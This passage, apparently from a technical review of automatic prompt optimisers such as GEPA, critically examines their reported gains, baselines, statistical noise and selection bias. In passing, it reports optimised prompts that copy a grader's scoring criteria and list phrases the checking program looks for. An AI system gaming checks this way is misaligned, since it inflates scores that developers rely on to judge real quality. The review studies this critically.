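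The ICLR abstract also claims a lead over MIPROv2 of "over 10 percentage points". The lead was that large on some tasks, including PUPA and AIME 2025, where it reached 12 points. Averaged over the six tasks, it was about 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini.

The claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench alone. GEPA found its best prompt for that task after 678 rollouts, while GRPO ran for a fixed 24,000. The ratio was about 11 on PUPA and under 4 on HotpotQA and HoVer. GEPA's lead over GRPO was also smallest on IFBench, at 2.7 points.

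The 678 rollouts cover GEPA's search only up to its best prompt, while the 24,000 cover GRPO's whole schedule. A developer doesn't know in advance when the best prompt will turn up, so they have to run the full search. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026), a study of GEPA's merging step that reuses the original budgets, gives the full budget for IFBench as 3,593 rollouts. GRPO used a little under seven times as many, so GEPA's saving is still large, especially for a pipeline whose rollouts involve slow or expensive tools.

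### What a shared budget controls

The comparison with MIPROv2 is more closely matched. Agrawal and colleagues recorded how many rollouts MIPROv2 used on each task, then capped GEPA at about the same number. The two totals differ by at most 10.15%, so GEPA's advantage didn't come from using far more rollouts. The GPT-4.1 Mini experiments also cost similar amounts, $86 with GEPA and $76 with MIPROv2.

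With the same number of rollouts, GEPA gets more information than MIPROv2 or GRPO. Its proposer receives written feedback as well as the score, and on IFBench this feedback names the constraints that the response broke. MIPROv2's search and GRPO learn from the score alone. Agrawal and colleagues set out to demonstrate this advantage, and a developer who can write good feedback will benefit from it. The gain is likely to be smaller when the metric returns only pass or fail, because these results don't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the search algorithm.

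GEPA's pool of varied candidates also seems to matter. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced it with a rule that always edits the best prompt so far, the average score with Qwen3 8B fell from 61.3 to 54.9, slightly below MIPROv2's 55.1. This version still used written feedback, which suggests that feedback alone does not explain GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 on that model.

### Baselines, tasks and chance

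A method's lead also depends on how well its developers tuned the competing methods. Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 on its "heavy" preset and tried several values by hand for three of GRPO's settings. GRPO still learned very little. On HotpotQA it gained one point from 24,000 rollouts, about 160 attempts at each of the 150 training tasks. Reinforcement learning may do badly with so few tasks, or other settings might have worked better.

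GEPA's lead over GRPO is probably not due to the use of LoRA in the main experiments. LoRA reduces computation by training only a small set of added weights. When Agrawal and colleagues instead used GRPO to train all the model's weights on a shorter version of the HoVer task, GEPA's lead was about as large as before.

Another baseline is the unoptimised system. GEPA's starting prompts are very simple, so a gain over them shows what automation adds to a first draft, but not what it adds to a prompt that a developer has spent a week improving.

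Reported gains can also mislead when the baseline is borrowed from another paper. *GEPA-Curator* (2026), which introduces a modified version of GEPA, reports that ordinary GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average on four tasks from 35.5% to 56.8%. The 56.8% comes from new runs, but the 35.5% comes from Agrawal and colleagues' paper. On AIME 2025, the borrowed baseline works out at about 27%, against 64.7% in the new GEPA run. Some of that gap could come from differences in set-up, such as how long the model may reason before it answers. The comparison between GEPA and GEPA-Curator is more reliable because it uses matched runs, and it shows an average difference of only 1.1 points.

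The choice of tasks can also change the ranking. Agrawal and colleagues took most of their tasks from LangProBe, and both HotpotQA and HoVer suit GEPA because the feedback can identify exactly which documents are missing. Feedback on a maths problem is less useful if it only marks the answer wrong. *p1* (2026) compared its own optimiser with GEPA on small Qwen3 models. GEPA stayed close to the unoptimised score on reasoning tasks but did well on IFBench, where Agrawal and colleagues had found its smallest gains.

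Some of the reported gains may also be due to chance. The main GEPA tables give one score for each combination of task, model and optimiser, without error bars. If the true success rate is 60%, a score on 300 test tasks has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Each of GEPA's leads over MIPROv2 on IFBench (2.4 and 3.6 points) and HoVer (5.0 and 3.3 points) is therefore weak evidence on its own. The leads on HotpotQA and PUPA are more convincing, and chance alone is unlikely to put GEPA ahead in all eight comparisons.

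That standard error covers only the choice of test tasks, but a second run of the optimiser could also find a different prompt. Agrawal and colleagues' results with merging suggest that this variation may be large. Turning merging on raised GPT-4.1 Mini's four-task average from 67.0 to 68.7 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 61.3 to 57.6. On IFBench, Qwen3 8B fell from 38.6 to 28.2, well below its score with the unoptimised prompt. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the declines to the timing of the merges and the share of the budget spent on them, but with one run of each version, ordinary variation between runs could also explain them.

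The GEPA project page advertises a smaller experiment, in which GPT-4.1 Mini's score on AIME 2025 rose from 46.6% to 56.6%. The example code allows 150 rollouts, enough to run the 45 validation problems only about three times. The test has 30 problems, so a ten-point gain means solving three more. The paper reports an unoptimised score of 49.3% for the same model and test, nearly three points higher than the project page's.

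### TextGrad and structure search

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested their method, TextGrad, with GPT-3.5. On an object-counting task, it raised accuracy from 77.8% with the starting prompt to 91.9%, compared with 84.9% for an older method, DSPy's random search over demonstrations. On GSM8K, both methods raised accuracy from 72.9% to 81.1%. TextGrad achieved these results without demonstrations. However, the tasks were short and used a single prompt, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

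Agrawal and colleagues later ran TextGrad on their own pipelines, where GEPA scored higher on average. They gave both tools the same data, starting prompts, rollout budget, metric and feedback functions, except that TextGrad could not take separate feedback for each module and had to infer which step had failed. They also checked that the unoptimised systems scored within 0.5% of each other. The comparison shows how the two tools perform as released, but part of GEPA's advantage may come from the extra feedback.

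Wu and colleagues addressed the same difficulty with OPTIMAS, which trains a separate scoring model for each component of a pipeline. They report an average relative improvement of 11.92% over strong baselines on five systems. (A relative improvement of 10% takes a score of 50 to 55, not 60.) They also found that DSPy improved a question-answering pipeline but could make others worse, including one for product recommendation. OPTIMAS can tune model weights and the choice of model as well as prompts, so its gains do not come only from better wording.

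More recent methods edit the program too. *optimize_anything* (2026) extends GEPA from prompts to code and agent designs, and *FAPO* (2026) describes an optimiser that starts with prompts and changes the pipeline only when prompt edits seem insufficient. FAPO's developers compared it with GEPA on six benchmarks and three models, with three trials of each. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4-mini, with the standard deviation across trials:

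| Task | Unoptimised | GEPA | FAPO | What FAPO changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (exact match) | 55.6 ± 3.2 | 56.2 ± 3.5 | 69.6 ± 1.5 | Prompts |
| HoVer | 26.3 ± 1.0 | 31.8 ± 2.1 | 80.3 ± 9.6 | Prompts and pipeline |
| IFBench | 24.5 ± 1.2 | 48.4 ± 0.4 | 86.1 ± 10.8 | Prompts and pipeline |

The gains on HoVer and IFBench are far larger than any in the GEPA paper. On HoVer, FAPO traced the failures to searches that retrieved too little of the relevant material, which better prompts may not be able to fix. GEPA could edit only the prompts in this comparison, so these two rows mostly show the value of being able to change the pipeline. The standard deviations of about ten points also mean that FAPO's results can differ widely between runs.

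The comparison is fairer when both optimisers edited only prompts, and FAPO won nine of those 12 cases. In six of the 12, the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages did not overlap, which FAPO's developers take as a sign of statistical significance. This is suggestive at best, because three trials give a poor estimate of how much the results vary.

### What a higher exact-match score leaves open

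Part of a rise in exact match can come from wording alone, as in the Harrow Bridge example. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's validation score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 85.9% to 91.9%. The new prompt included rules to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice letters in the format of the reference answers, which turned near-misses into matches.

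Wording may also account for part of GPT-4.1 Mini's 31-point gain on HotpotQA, since shorter answers could match the reference more often. Better retrieval probably contributed too, because GEPA's feedback concerned missing documents and the optimised search prompt gives sensible advice on how to find them. Measuring each share would require marking the answers from before and after optimisation for meaning as well as wording.

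Even that check would cover only the answers, because exact match does not score the accompanying evidence, reasoning steps or stated confidence. HoVer's score comes closer to measuring evidence, but it covers only retrieval. AIME's reference answers are whole numbers, so wording hardly matters, but the derivation is still not scored. None of the six metrics uses stated confidence.

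## Independent comparisons and ablations

Researchers introducing their own optimisers reported most of the gains described so far. Others have since tested those optimisers on the same tasks and on new ones. Some have also run ablations, removing or sabotaging one part of a method to see how much the scores depend on it. Several of these researchers also propose their own methods, so their comparisons are independent of the original developers but not always neutral.

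### GEPA in other hands

Chen ran GEPA on its original six benchmarks with the same two models and the published settings. The average score rose from 50.2% to 61.1% with GPT-4.1 Mini and from 51.1% to 62.5% with Qwen3 8B, reproducing the original gain of about 11 points. GEPA also beat MIPROv2 again, but by 4 to 5 points rather than the roughly 7 that Agrawal and colleagues reported.

Results on individual tasks matched the original less closely. On IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 1.7 points, compared with 4.9 in the original. On AIME 2025, GEPA raised the same model's score from 40.0% to 48.0%, but the GEPA paper reports 49.3% for that model without optimisation.

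Yang and Li (2026) found in *Compile as Hypothesis* that such gaps can arise even when the prompt stays the same. They ran one prompt twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, and its score fell from 0.87 to 0.65 within 48 hours. They attribute the drop to a change in how the provider served the model. They also found a commercial gateway sending calls to a different model during outages. Because a 22-point drop is larger than most optimisation gains, they compare only prompts run on the same day.

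Merging candidates also hurt performance on IFBench in Chen's run, where Qwen3 8B scored 29.1% with merging and 38.6% unoptimised. The GEPA paper reported a similar drop, which is now less likely to be due to chance.

GEPA has also helped on tasks that its developers did not choose. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, the DeepSeek model's gain on MATH-500 held up on the test set, where accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. If the new prompt had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about five times in a thousand. A hand-written prompt gained only 2.0 points, which could easily be luck. GEPA's prompt also cut the average response time from 66 to 46 seconds. GEPA's results come from a single optimisation run, and a second run might have produced a worse prompt.

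Gains were smaller in *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026), where GEPA rewrote the instruction a model follows to choose among specialist agents for each problem. Accuracy rose by 2.5 and 1.5 points on maths with two models and by 3.4 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. It fell by 0.4 points on SWE-bench Lite, which tests repairs to real software. The Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with a test of 58 tasks, in which case the gain was two more tasks solved.

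### Expert-written prompts as the baseline

*To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question* (Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk, 2026) compares GEPA's prompts with prompts written by experts, a harder baseline than the simple prompts GEPA starts from. The researchers, who work at the translation company Smartling, tested five models on three tasks: inserting required glossary terms into a translation, translating from scratch, and finding and classifying translation errors. They ran GEPA on its "light" setting, which proposes the fewest candidates.

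On the first two tasks, most differences between expert and optimised prompts were too small to rule out chance. GEPA's prompts got more of the required terms inserted in the three-stage version of the glossary task, where GPT-4.1 Mini inserted 91% of them, compared with 77% with the expert prompt. The expert prompt did clearly better in translation with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scoring 60.8 against 58.5 on BLEU, which is based on the word sequences a translation shares with a reference.

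In the single-stage version of the error-finding task, the expert prompts were best at detecting errors with all five models, significantly so with three, but GEPA was often better at naming the type of error. With GPT-5.4-mini, optimisation raised the score for error types from 0.33 to 0.49 but lowered the detection score from 0.53 to 0.49. The expert prompt scored 0.60 on detection.

The metric lets a prompt improve its average score by classifying errors better, even if it detects slightly fewer of them. A system scores 0 if it is wrong about whether a translation contains an error and 1 if it correctly reports none. If it correctly detects an error, it scores 0.5, plus up to 0.5 more for the right type and severity. When the developers split the task into two stages and optimised detection separately, GEPA beat the experts on detection with four of the five models.

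GEPA also had the advantage of using 60% of the professionally annotated data for training and validation, while an expert can in principle write a prompt with no labelled examples. Expert-written prompts may do better than optimised ones when labels are scarce. In *MAGE* (2026), well-designed fixed prompts beat every feedback-driven optimiser tested with only 30 training examples.

### Optimising with wrong answers

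If optimisers learn from mistakes, giving them false information about what counts as a mistake should worsen their results. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and TextGrad's three-call procedure (criticism, attribution, rewrite). The datasets were GPQA Diamond, Web of Lies (a logic puzzle about who is lying) and Multistep Arithmetic, which defines its own mathematical operators.

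Each run worked through 30 training questions, three at a time. In the "naive" runs, every rewrite replaced the old prompt without being tested. In the "validated" runs, the optimiser wrote three versions, tried them on 50 validation questions, and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt. Each configuration had 30 naive runs and 5 validated runs.

Melcer and colleagues then put wrong reference answers into the feedback. They used the next option in the list for GPQA, a random answer for Web of Lies, and a number up to ten away from the right one for the arithmetic. Test accuracy was not significantly lower than in runs with correct answers in any of the 12 comparisons, whereas a true gradient computed from wrong targets would point the wrong way.

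Their preferred explanation is that optimisation mostly adds general advice and information about the task's format to the prompts. Typical additions are instructions to reason step by step, keep answers short enough to fit the length limit, or avoid concluding "unknown". An LLM can write such advice after reading a few questions and outputs, even if the reference answers are wrong.

The evidence is much stronger for naive runs than for validated ones. Naive runs had 30 trials, which gave each comparison a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations). Validated runs had 5 trials, which gave a 12% chance. Most practical optimisers, including GEPA, validate their candidates, so the evidence is weakest for the methods people use.

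Wrong answers may also do more harm in the validation set than in the training set, though five trials are too few to settle the point. In an exploratory test on Multistep Arithmetic, accuracy fell when the validation answers were wrong as well as the training answers (*p* = 0.024, just inside the threshold of 0.025). One plausible reason is that a wrong validation answer directly changes which candidate is selected.

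Removing the reference answers lowered accuracy on Web of Lies in the naive runs, although using wrong ones had not. Perhaps the optimiser can still learn from a wrong answer what kind of answer the task requires. *PrefPO*'s developers report that their optimiser, which can run with or without labels, did almost as well without them on six of nine reasoning tasks.

Other ablations by Melcer and colleagues test what the feedback contributes. Asking an LLM to rephrase the prompt had no significant effect. Asking it to improve the prompt without seeing any examples helped on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. Feedback from actual runs did better than this on Multistep Arithmetic, and on Web of Lies in the naive runs, so the examples were useful. Dividing the process into three calls mattered less, since a single call that went straight from the evaluation to a new prompt did about as well in five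 of six comparisons and significantly worse only on Web of Lies without validation.

A rising score does not guarantee that the training labels are correct. An optimiser can add good general advice to the prompt and improve accuracy while a systematic error in those labels goes unnoticed.

### How much the search method adds

Chen asked a related question about GEPA's machinery. The test used a stripped-down control, Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS), which closely follows APE. DCPS shows an LLM a few random training examples, asks for a prompt, scores that prompt on 15 to 50 validation tasks, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. It has no written feedback, no Pareto set and no merging. These are the test scores with GPT-4.1 Mini, in per cent:

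| Task | Unoptimised | DCPS | GEPA | Rollouts, DCPS / GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 1,020 / 6,871 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 620 / 3,593 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 7,068 / 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 920 / 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 320 / 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 620 / 1,839 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 1,761 / 3,936 |

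The averages are identical to two decimal places, and DCPS cost $7.70 compared with $11.34 for GEPA. Most of the average gain therefore seems achievable with only a supply of plausible prompts and a way to choose between them.

The exact tie partly results from how Chen set the budgets. DCPS first ran on HoVer with 620 rollouts and scored 45.7%. Chen judged that budget too small and instead reported a run with 7,068 rollouts. Using the first score would put DCPS's average at about 59.6%, a point and a half behind GEPA, though with far fewer rollouts. Each figure comes from a single run.

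GEPA kept its lead on HotpotQA, where DCPS lacks the feedback about missing documents. Raising DCPS's budget there to 6,120 rollouts closed most of the gap when using GPT-4.1 Mini (63.7% to 65.0%) but did not help with Qwen3 8B. Chen points out that GEPA's other mechanisms could also explain its lead, since DCPS removes all of them at once.

More search can make the result worse. When Chen tripled DCPS's budget on LiveBench-Math, validation accuracy rose and test accuracy fell, an example of selection optimism. The choice of validation tasks also mattered. On AIME with Qwen3 8B, using the first 15 validation problems gave a validation score of 73.3% and a test score of 46.0%. Using 15 random problems gave a lower validation score, 66.7%, but a higher test score, 55.3%.

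The largest gap was on IFBench, where a DCPS prompt scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on the test set. Chen calls this a winner's curse, but the new kinds of constraint in the test set probably contributed too.

Chen made a similar comparison for StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Without that training, StablePrompt did as well on classification at about a third of the cost. Training still added 1.8 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 2.3 points on tasks with more open-ended outputs.

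Chang and Chen (2026), in *Naive Prompt Optimization*, kept the written feedback but removed the population of candidates. A "teacher" model reads the results of each round and repeatedly revises a single prompt. In results they call preliminary, they report that this method matches or beats GEPA with fewer rollouts, and that its advantage grows with a stronger teacher. In contrast, Agrawal and colleagues had found that a similar simplification, always editing the best prompt so far, lowered Qwen3 8B's score by more than six points. Chang and Chen suggest that a better teacher might make up for a simpler search, but the two experiments also differ in their tasks and methods.

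MIPROv2 and TextGrad tune the prompts of a whole pipeline together. This added complexity is worthwhile only if the best prompt for one module depends on the prompt of another. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They built two-agent pipelines, wrote ten prompts for each agent, and scored all 100 pairs on 30 questions. Repeating this for three tasks and two models took 18,000 evaluations.

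They then used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. On HotpotQA with Claude Haiku 4.5, differences between questions accounted for 91.3% of the variation, the separate effects of the two prompts for 0.4%, and the interaction between them for 0.2%. The interaction was not significant for any combination of task and model. Choosing the best pair of prompts, rather than the best prompt for each agent separately, raised the score by at most 3.3 points, the equivalent of one question in 30.

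For pipelines like these, tuning each prompt separately should work about as well. The finding may not extend to longer pipelines or ones with feedback loops. It may also fail where one agent must pass data to the next in an exact format, and Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the test there.

### Which edits go with gains

While the studies above compare whole methods, Gong and Wen (2026) looked at individual prompt revisions in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*. They collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy runs with MIPROv2, over 11 benchmarks and five models, and recorded how accuracy changed with each revision. GPT-4o rated every prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, such as clarity, irrelevant content and advice to monitor one's own reasoning.

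For each feature, Gong and Wen compared revisions that raised it with revisions that did not. The raw comparison would be unfair, because optimisers make different edits to different prompts. They therefore gave extra weight to revisions that were unusual for a prompt in that state. If an optimiser normally adds self-checking advice to short prompts, for example, the occasional long prompt that receives it counts for more. The estimate is the weighted average change in accuracy among revisions that raised the feature, minus the same average among the rest. With *R* for the first set of revisions, *S* for the second, *g* for the change in accuracy and *w* for the weight, this is

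$$\frac{\sum_{r \in R} w_r\, g_r}{\sum_{r \in R} w_r} - \frac{\sum_{s \in S} w_s\, g_s}{\sum_{s \in S} w_s}$$

They ran 60 such tests, one for each feature in each of five groups of tasks. If no feature were associated with accuracy, about three tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Eleven passed, and two still passed after a correction for the number of tests.

Both surviving associations concern tasks that involve a sequence of operations, such as joining the last letters of several words. Revisions that added redundant or irrelevant material did 6.0 points worse than other revisions. Revisions that added advice about monitoring one's reasoning did 6.2 points better, but that association changed sign in one of the three checks that each left out a dataset.

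Neither result shows that the edit caused the change. An optimiser often alters several features of a prompt in one revision. It also tends to add advice after a failure, and a prompt that has just scored badly by chance will usually score better next time regardless of the edit.

Gong and Wen also report that more complex prompts tended to go with lower accuracy on maths and on questions that need several facts. In the main tests, however, none of the associations for these two groups of tasks remained significant after the correction. They report similar patterns in another 17,708 revisions from TextGrad and GEPA. The maths tasks also started at an average accuracy of 97%, so edits could lower accuracy much more than they could raise it.

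### Room for improvement

That ceiling may explain many of the mixed results. A prompt can only fix failures that better instructions would prevent, and a capable model may have few of those left.

Zhang and colleagues tested six optimisers, including APE, OPRO and a DSPy-style bootstrap but not GEPA or MIPROv2, on four tasks. Each optimiser tried about 100 candidate prompts using 20 training questions, and the test set had 100. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 49% of the 72 runs scored below the unoptimised prompt, hence the "coin flip" in the paper's title. About half would score below it by chance if none of the new prompts were really better or worse, so the result doesn't show that optimisation did serious damage half the time.

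The overall figure also combines results that differ greatly by task. On HelpSteer2, all six methods beat the unoptimised prompt on average, and the best raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. On the other three tasks, 12 of the 18 averages were below the unoptimised score, and the largest gain was 1.1 points.

In HelpSteer2, the model must grade a response against a rubric and return the grades as JSON. Haiku can do this but writes prose unless told otherwise, and every method that reached 74 points arrived at the same output structure. The other tasks accept free-form text, which Haiku already writes well. The gain on HelpSteer2 is useful to anyone who needs valid JSON, but it does not show that Haiku became a better judge of responses.

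Zhang and colleagues turn this into a quick check. A developer writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts, tries them on 20 held-out questions, and goes ahead with optimisation only if the best one beats the current prompt by more than 2 points. The rule separated the one success from the three failures in their data, but they derived it from that same data. It would need adjusting for pass-or-fail metrics, because each of the 20 questions is then worth 5 points and the best of 20 equally good prompts would often pass by luck.

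Yang and Li sort the possible causes of failure by whether a prompt can address them. Prompts can correct misunderstandings about format and instructions, but they can't supply knowledge the model lacks or help if the output is cut off. When Yang and Li limited outputs to 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), every optimiser they tried ended up near the lowest possible score.

For missing knowledge, they used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert problems. Six approaches, apparently including the unoptimised prompt and a hand-written one, tied on what they count as 190 problems (a subset of 90 and a second round of 100). The tie is weak evidence that the approaches perform equally well. In the first round each got only two or three of 30 test problems right, so an improvement in the true rate from 10% to 15% could easily have gone undetected. All six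 had overall scores of around 0.4 despite being right about a tenth of the time, so most of the score must have come from something other than right answers.

Their result on GPQA Diamond is more convincing. The main model, qwen3.8-flash, scored about 0.87 without optimisation. GEPA ran for 28 iterations and wrote several rules about the subject matter, but accepted none of the new prompts. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the same model got all 60 right, so no prompt could have raised its score. GEPA's developers reported gains on AIME 2025 with GPT-4.1 Mini, which had solved fewer than half of that year's problems without optimisation.

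Chen adjusts for differences in the starting point by measuring the share of the remaining errors that a method removes. With *B* for the unoptimised score and *M* for the optimised one, both in per cent, this is

$$\frac{M - B}{100 - B}$$

GEPA's 5.6-point gain on MATH-500 started from 85.2%, so it removed about 38% of the errors. Its 1.7-point gain on IFBench in Chen's experiments started from 48.1% and removed only 3%. IFBench left more room for improvement in theory, but GEPA found little that carried over to the new constraints. Calculating the share of errors removed assumes that a perfect score is possible, which isn't true if some reference answers are wrong.

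Prompt optimisation can still improve newer models' scores. In FAPO's experiments, GEPA roughly doubled GPT-5.4-mini's score on IFBench. Yang and Li found a gain of 0.14 with gpt-6 on a financial-analysis task where GEPA had gained almost nothing with qwen3.8-flash. Their paper gives two scores for the optimised gpt-6 prompt, 0.8914 and 0.8441, and only the lower one matches the stated gain over the unoptimised score of 0.7039.

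Part of that gain came from learning the marking scheme. GEPA's feedback listed scores for separate aspects of each answer, and the new prompt included a section of style rules that closely reproduced the scoring criteria. Removing that section lowered the score by 0.035, about a quarter of the gain. Yang and Li credit the rest to better instructions, such as clearer definitions of accounting terms and the order of calculations. That is plausible, since accuracy also rose, but one deletion from one prompt can't establish exactly how much of the gain came from each source.

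An optimiser can also fail when the starting prompt leaves plenty of room for improvement. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) started GEPA from a deliberately defective prompt on GSM8K, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their own optimiser, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the same prompt, so the model could solve most of the problems and GEPA had failed to find the fault. VISTA generates several explicit hypotheses about the cause of a failure, tests them separately, and sometimes restarts from scratch.

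GEPA keeps its starting prompt in the pool, so it should return a worse prompt only if the validation scores rank the candidates wrongly. This is one example chosen by the developers of a rival method, but it shows that a search that only revises existing prompts can fail to recover from a bad starting prompt.

### Transfer across models and tasks

An optimised prompt may stop helping when the model changes, and the tasks worth optimising can change too. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiments with Amazon's Nova Lite, running the optimisers again on the new model. Only one of the six methods improved scores on HelpSteer2, which had been the one clear success with Haiku. On Feedback-Bench, the number of methods that improved scores rose from one to four. Nova Lite's unoptimised score on HelpSteer2 was higher than Haiku's, so it may have needed less help with the format.

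Chang and Chen moved optimised prompts to other models without changing the wording and found similar improvements, especially within the same model family. This would make sense if the prompts were mostly format rules and general advice, because related models probably share default behaviours.

Zhang and colleagues expect the benefits to shrink as developers train models to reason step by step and follow output formats without being told to, and they recommend checking again after every model update. Their study of two models doesn't test this prediction, which would require a series of models from successive generations.

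How well an optimised prompt transfers to other tasks depends on what the optimiser wrote. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound* (2026), GEPA optimised an agent for Terminal-Bench 2.0 in two phases, and the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Much of the new text was lessons for individual, named tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. One lesson listed phrases that the checking program looks for in the output. Such notes could help a lot if the same task comes up again, but are little use on a different one.

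*p1* compares GEPA's prompts with its own and similarly concludes that GEPA "memorizes". Chen gives an example from PUPA, the privacy task, where GEPA's prompt ran to 6,074 characters and included special cases taken from training examples. The DCPS prompt was 1,459 characters long and scored four points higher. On HotpotQA, however, GEPA's much longer prompt did better, so length alone is a poor guide to how well a prompt performs.

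Yang and Li report much better transfer, with optimised prompts reused on a new task scoring up to 0.79 higher than prompts from a fresh search on that task. That gap is large because the fresh search failed badly. On contract analysis, a prompt optimised for maths scored 0.978, while the fresh search scored 0.185. The unoptimised contract prompt scored 0.977, so using the transferred prompt instead made almost no difference.

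### When gains appear, vanish or reverse

| Condition | Effect on the score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can produce the required format but does not do so by default | Gain | All six methods improved Haiku on HelpSteer2, by up to 6.8 points (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Feedback can name what a search missed | Gain, with an advantage for GEPA over simpler search | 36.1% to 65.0% on HotpotQA, against 59.0% for DCPS; single runs (Chen) |
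| The feedback contains wrong reference answers | Little or no loss of the gain | No significant drop on three datasets; weak evidence when candidates are validated (Melcer and colleagues) |
| The baseline is an expert's prompt | Gain mostly vanishes | Most translation and glossary differences not significant; mixed results on error-finding (Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues) |
| The task accepts free-form text that the model already writes well | Gain vanishes | Best gains of 0.6 to 1.1 points on three tasks, with 20 training questions (Zhang and colleagues) |
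| The model is already at or near the maximum score | No room for a gain | All 60 AIME problems right with qwen3.8-flash (Yang and Li) |
| The model lacks the knowledge, or a limit cuts off its output | No gain found | Ties on very hard questions, with few right answers to compare; lowest scores under a 150-token limit (Yang and Li) |
| The model changes | Gain can vanish or appear | Methods that improved HelpSteer2 went from six to one, and on Feedback-Bench from one to four (Zhang and colleagues) |
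| The search continues against a small validation set | Gain can shrink | Tripling the budget on LiveBench-Math raised validation accuracy and lowered test accuracy (Chen) |
| GEPA merges candidates on a task with strict constraints | Loss | 38.6% to 29.1% on IFBench with Qwen3 8B, close to the original developers' result (Chen) |
| The starting prompt has a serious defect | Loss, despite ample room | 23.81% to 13.50% on GSM8K with GEPA; one example from a rival's developers (Liu and colleagues) |

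## What formal analysis says about maximising an imperfect score

New tasks can show that a validation score was too high, as they did for Chen's IFBench prompt. They would not reveal repeated citations of the wrong document, because exact match does not score citations on new questions either.

To separate the two errors, let $\hat{J}_N(p)$ be the average score of prompt *p* on *N* validation tasks, $\hat{J}(p)$ its average over an unlimited supply of such tasks, and $J(p)$ the true quality of its work on the same 0-to-1 scale. Then

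$$\hat{J}_N(p) - J(p) = \big[\hat{J}_N(p) - \hat{J}(p)\big] + \big[\hat{J}(p) - J(p)\big]$$

The first bracket is sampling error, which tends to shrink as *N* grows. Picking the top scorer makes this error positive on average, which is selection optimism. The second bracket is metric error, which does not depend on *N*. In the Harrow Bridge example the metric error was 0.4, and adding a thousand questions with the same mix of outputs would not change it.

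Testing on more tasks can even make it more likely that the worse prompt is chosen. Suppose prompt A has a long-run score of 0.80 and a true quality of 0.75, while prompt B scores 0.85 by guessing more often and has a true quality of 0.60. On 50 pass-or-fail tasks, B outscores A roughly three times in four. On 1,000 tasks it nearly always does, because the larger set gives a more accurate estimate of each prompt's long-run score, and B's is higher.

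### Lucky winners under a sound metric

Suppose an optimiser tests 20 prompts on 50 tasks each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore about 82%, although it is no better than the others. With 500 tasks the standard error is about 2 points and the excess about 4. Halving the excess takes four times as many tasks. It grows slowly with the number of prompts, so testing 100 prompts on 50 tasks would raise it from 12 points to about 16.

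Optimisers often score all their prompts on the same tasks, so the errors in the scores are correlated. An easy sample raises all 20 scores, so only luck specific to one prompt affects which prompt wins. If *ρ* is the correlation between two prompts' results on the same task, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). At *ρ* = 0.75, the 12-point excess falls to 6. At 0.91, roughly the share of variation that came from the questions in the two-agent HotpotQA experiment, it falls to about 3.5. Luck shared by all the prompts still makes the winner's score uncertain, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

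*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for machine-learning models in general, reusing one test set causes less overfitting when the models make similar predictions. This may explain why some image benchmarks stayed useful after years of reuse.

Real candidates also differ in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this by giving the candidates' true accuracies a standard deviation *s* and each candidate's own noise a standard deviation *e*. On a fresh set of tasks, the score of the best of *K* candidates then overstates its accuracy by an average of

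$$\kappa_K \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

where *κ*ₖ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution (1.87 for 20 draws). With *s* = 0 and *e* = 6.5 points, this gives the 12 points of the example. With *s* and *e* both at 6.5 points it gives 8.6, and the winner really is 8.6 points better than the average candidate. Half of its apparent lead is genuine.

Accepting a rewrite only if it beats the current prompt does not remove the bias. Suppose a rewrite is truly 6 points worse than the current prompt and the measured difference has a standard error of 6 points. It will still pass about 16% of the time, and when it does, it will look about 3 points better on average. In Hu and Tang's experiments, where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first were real improvements.

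Hu and Tang also scored the prompts on 600 held-out items. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loops used 16 items to choose between prompts, and by 1 to 5 points when they used 256.

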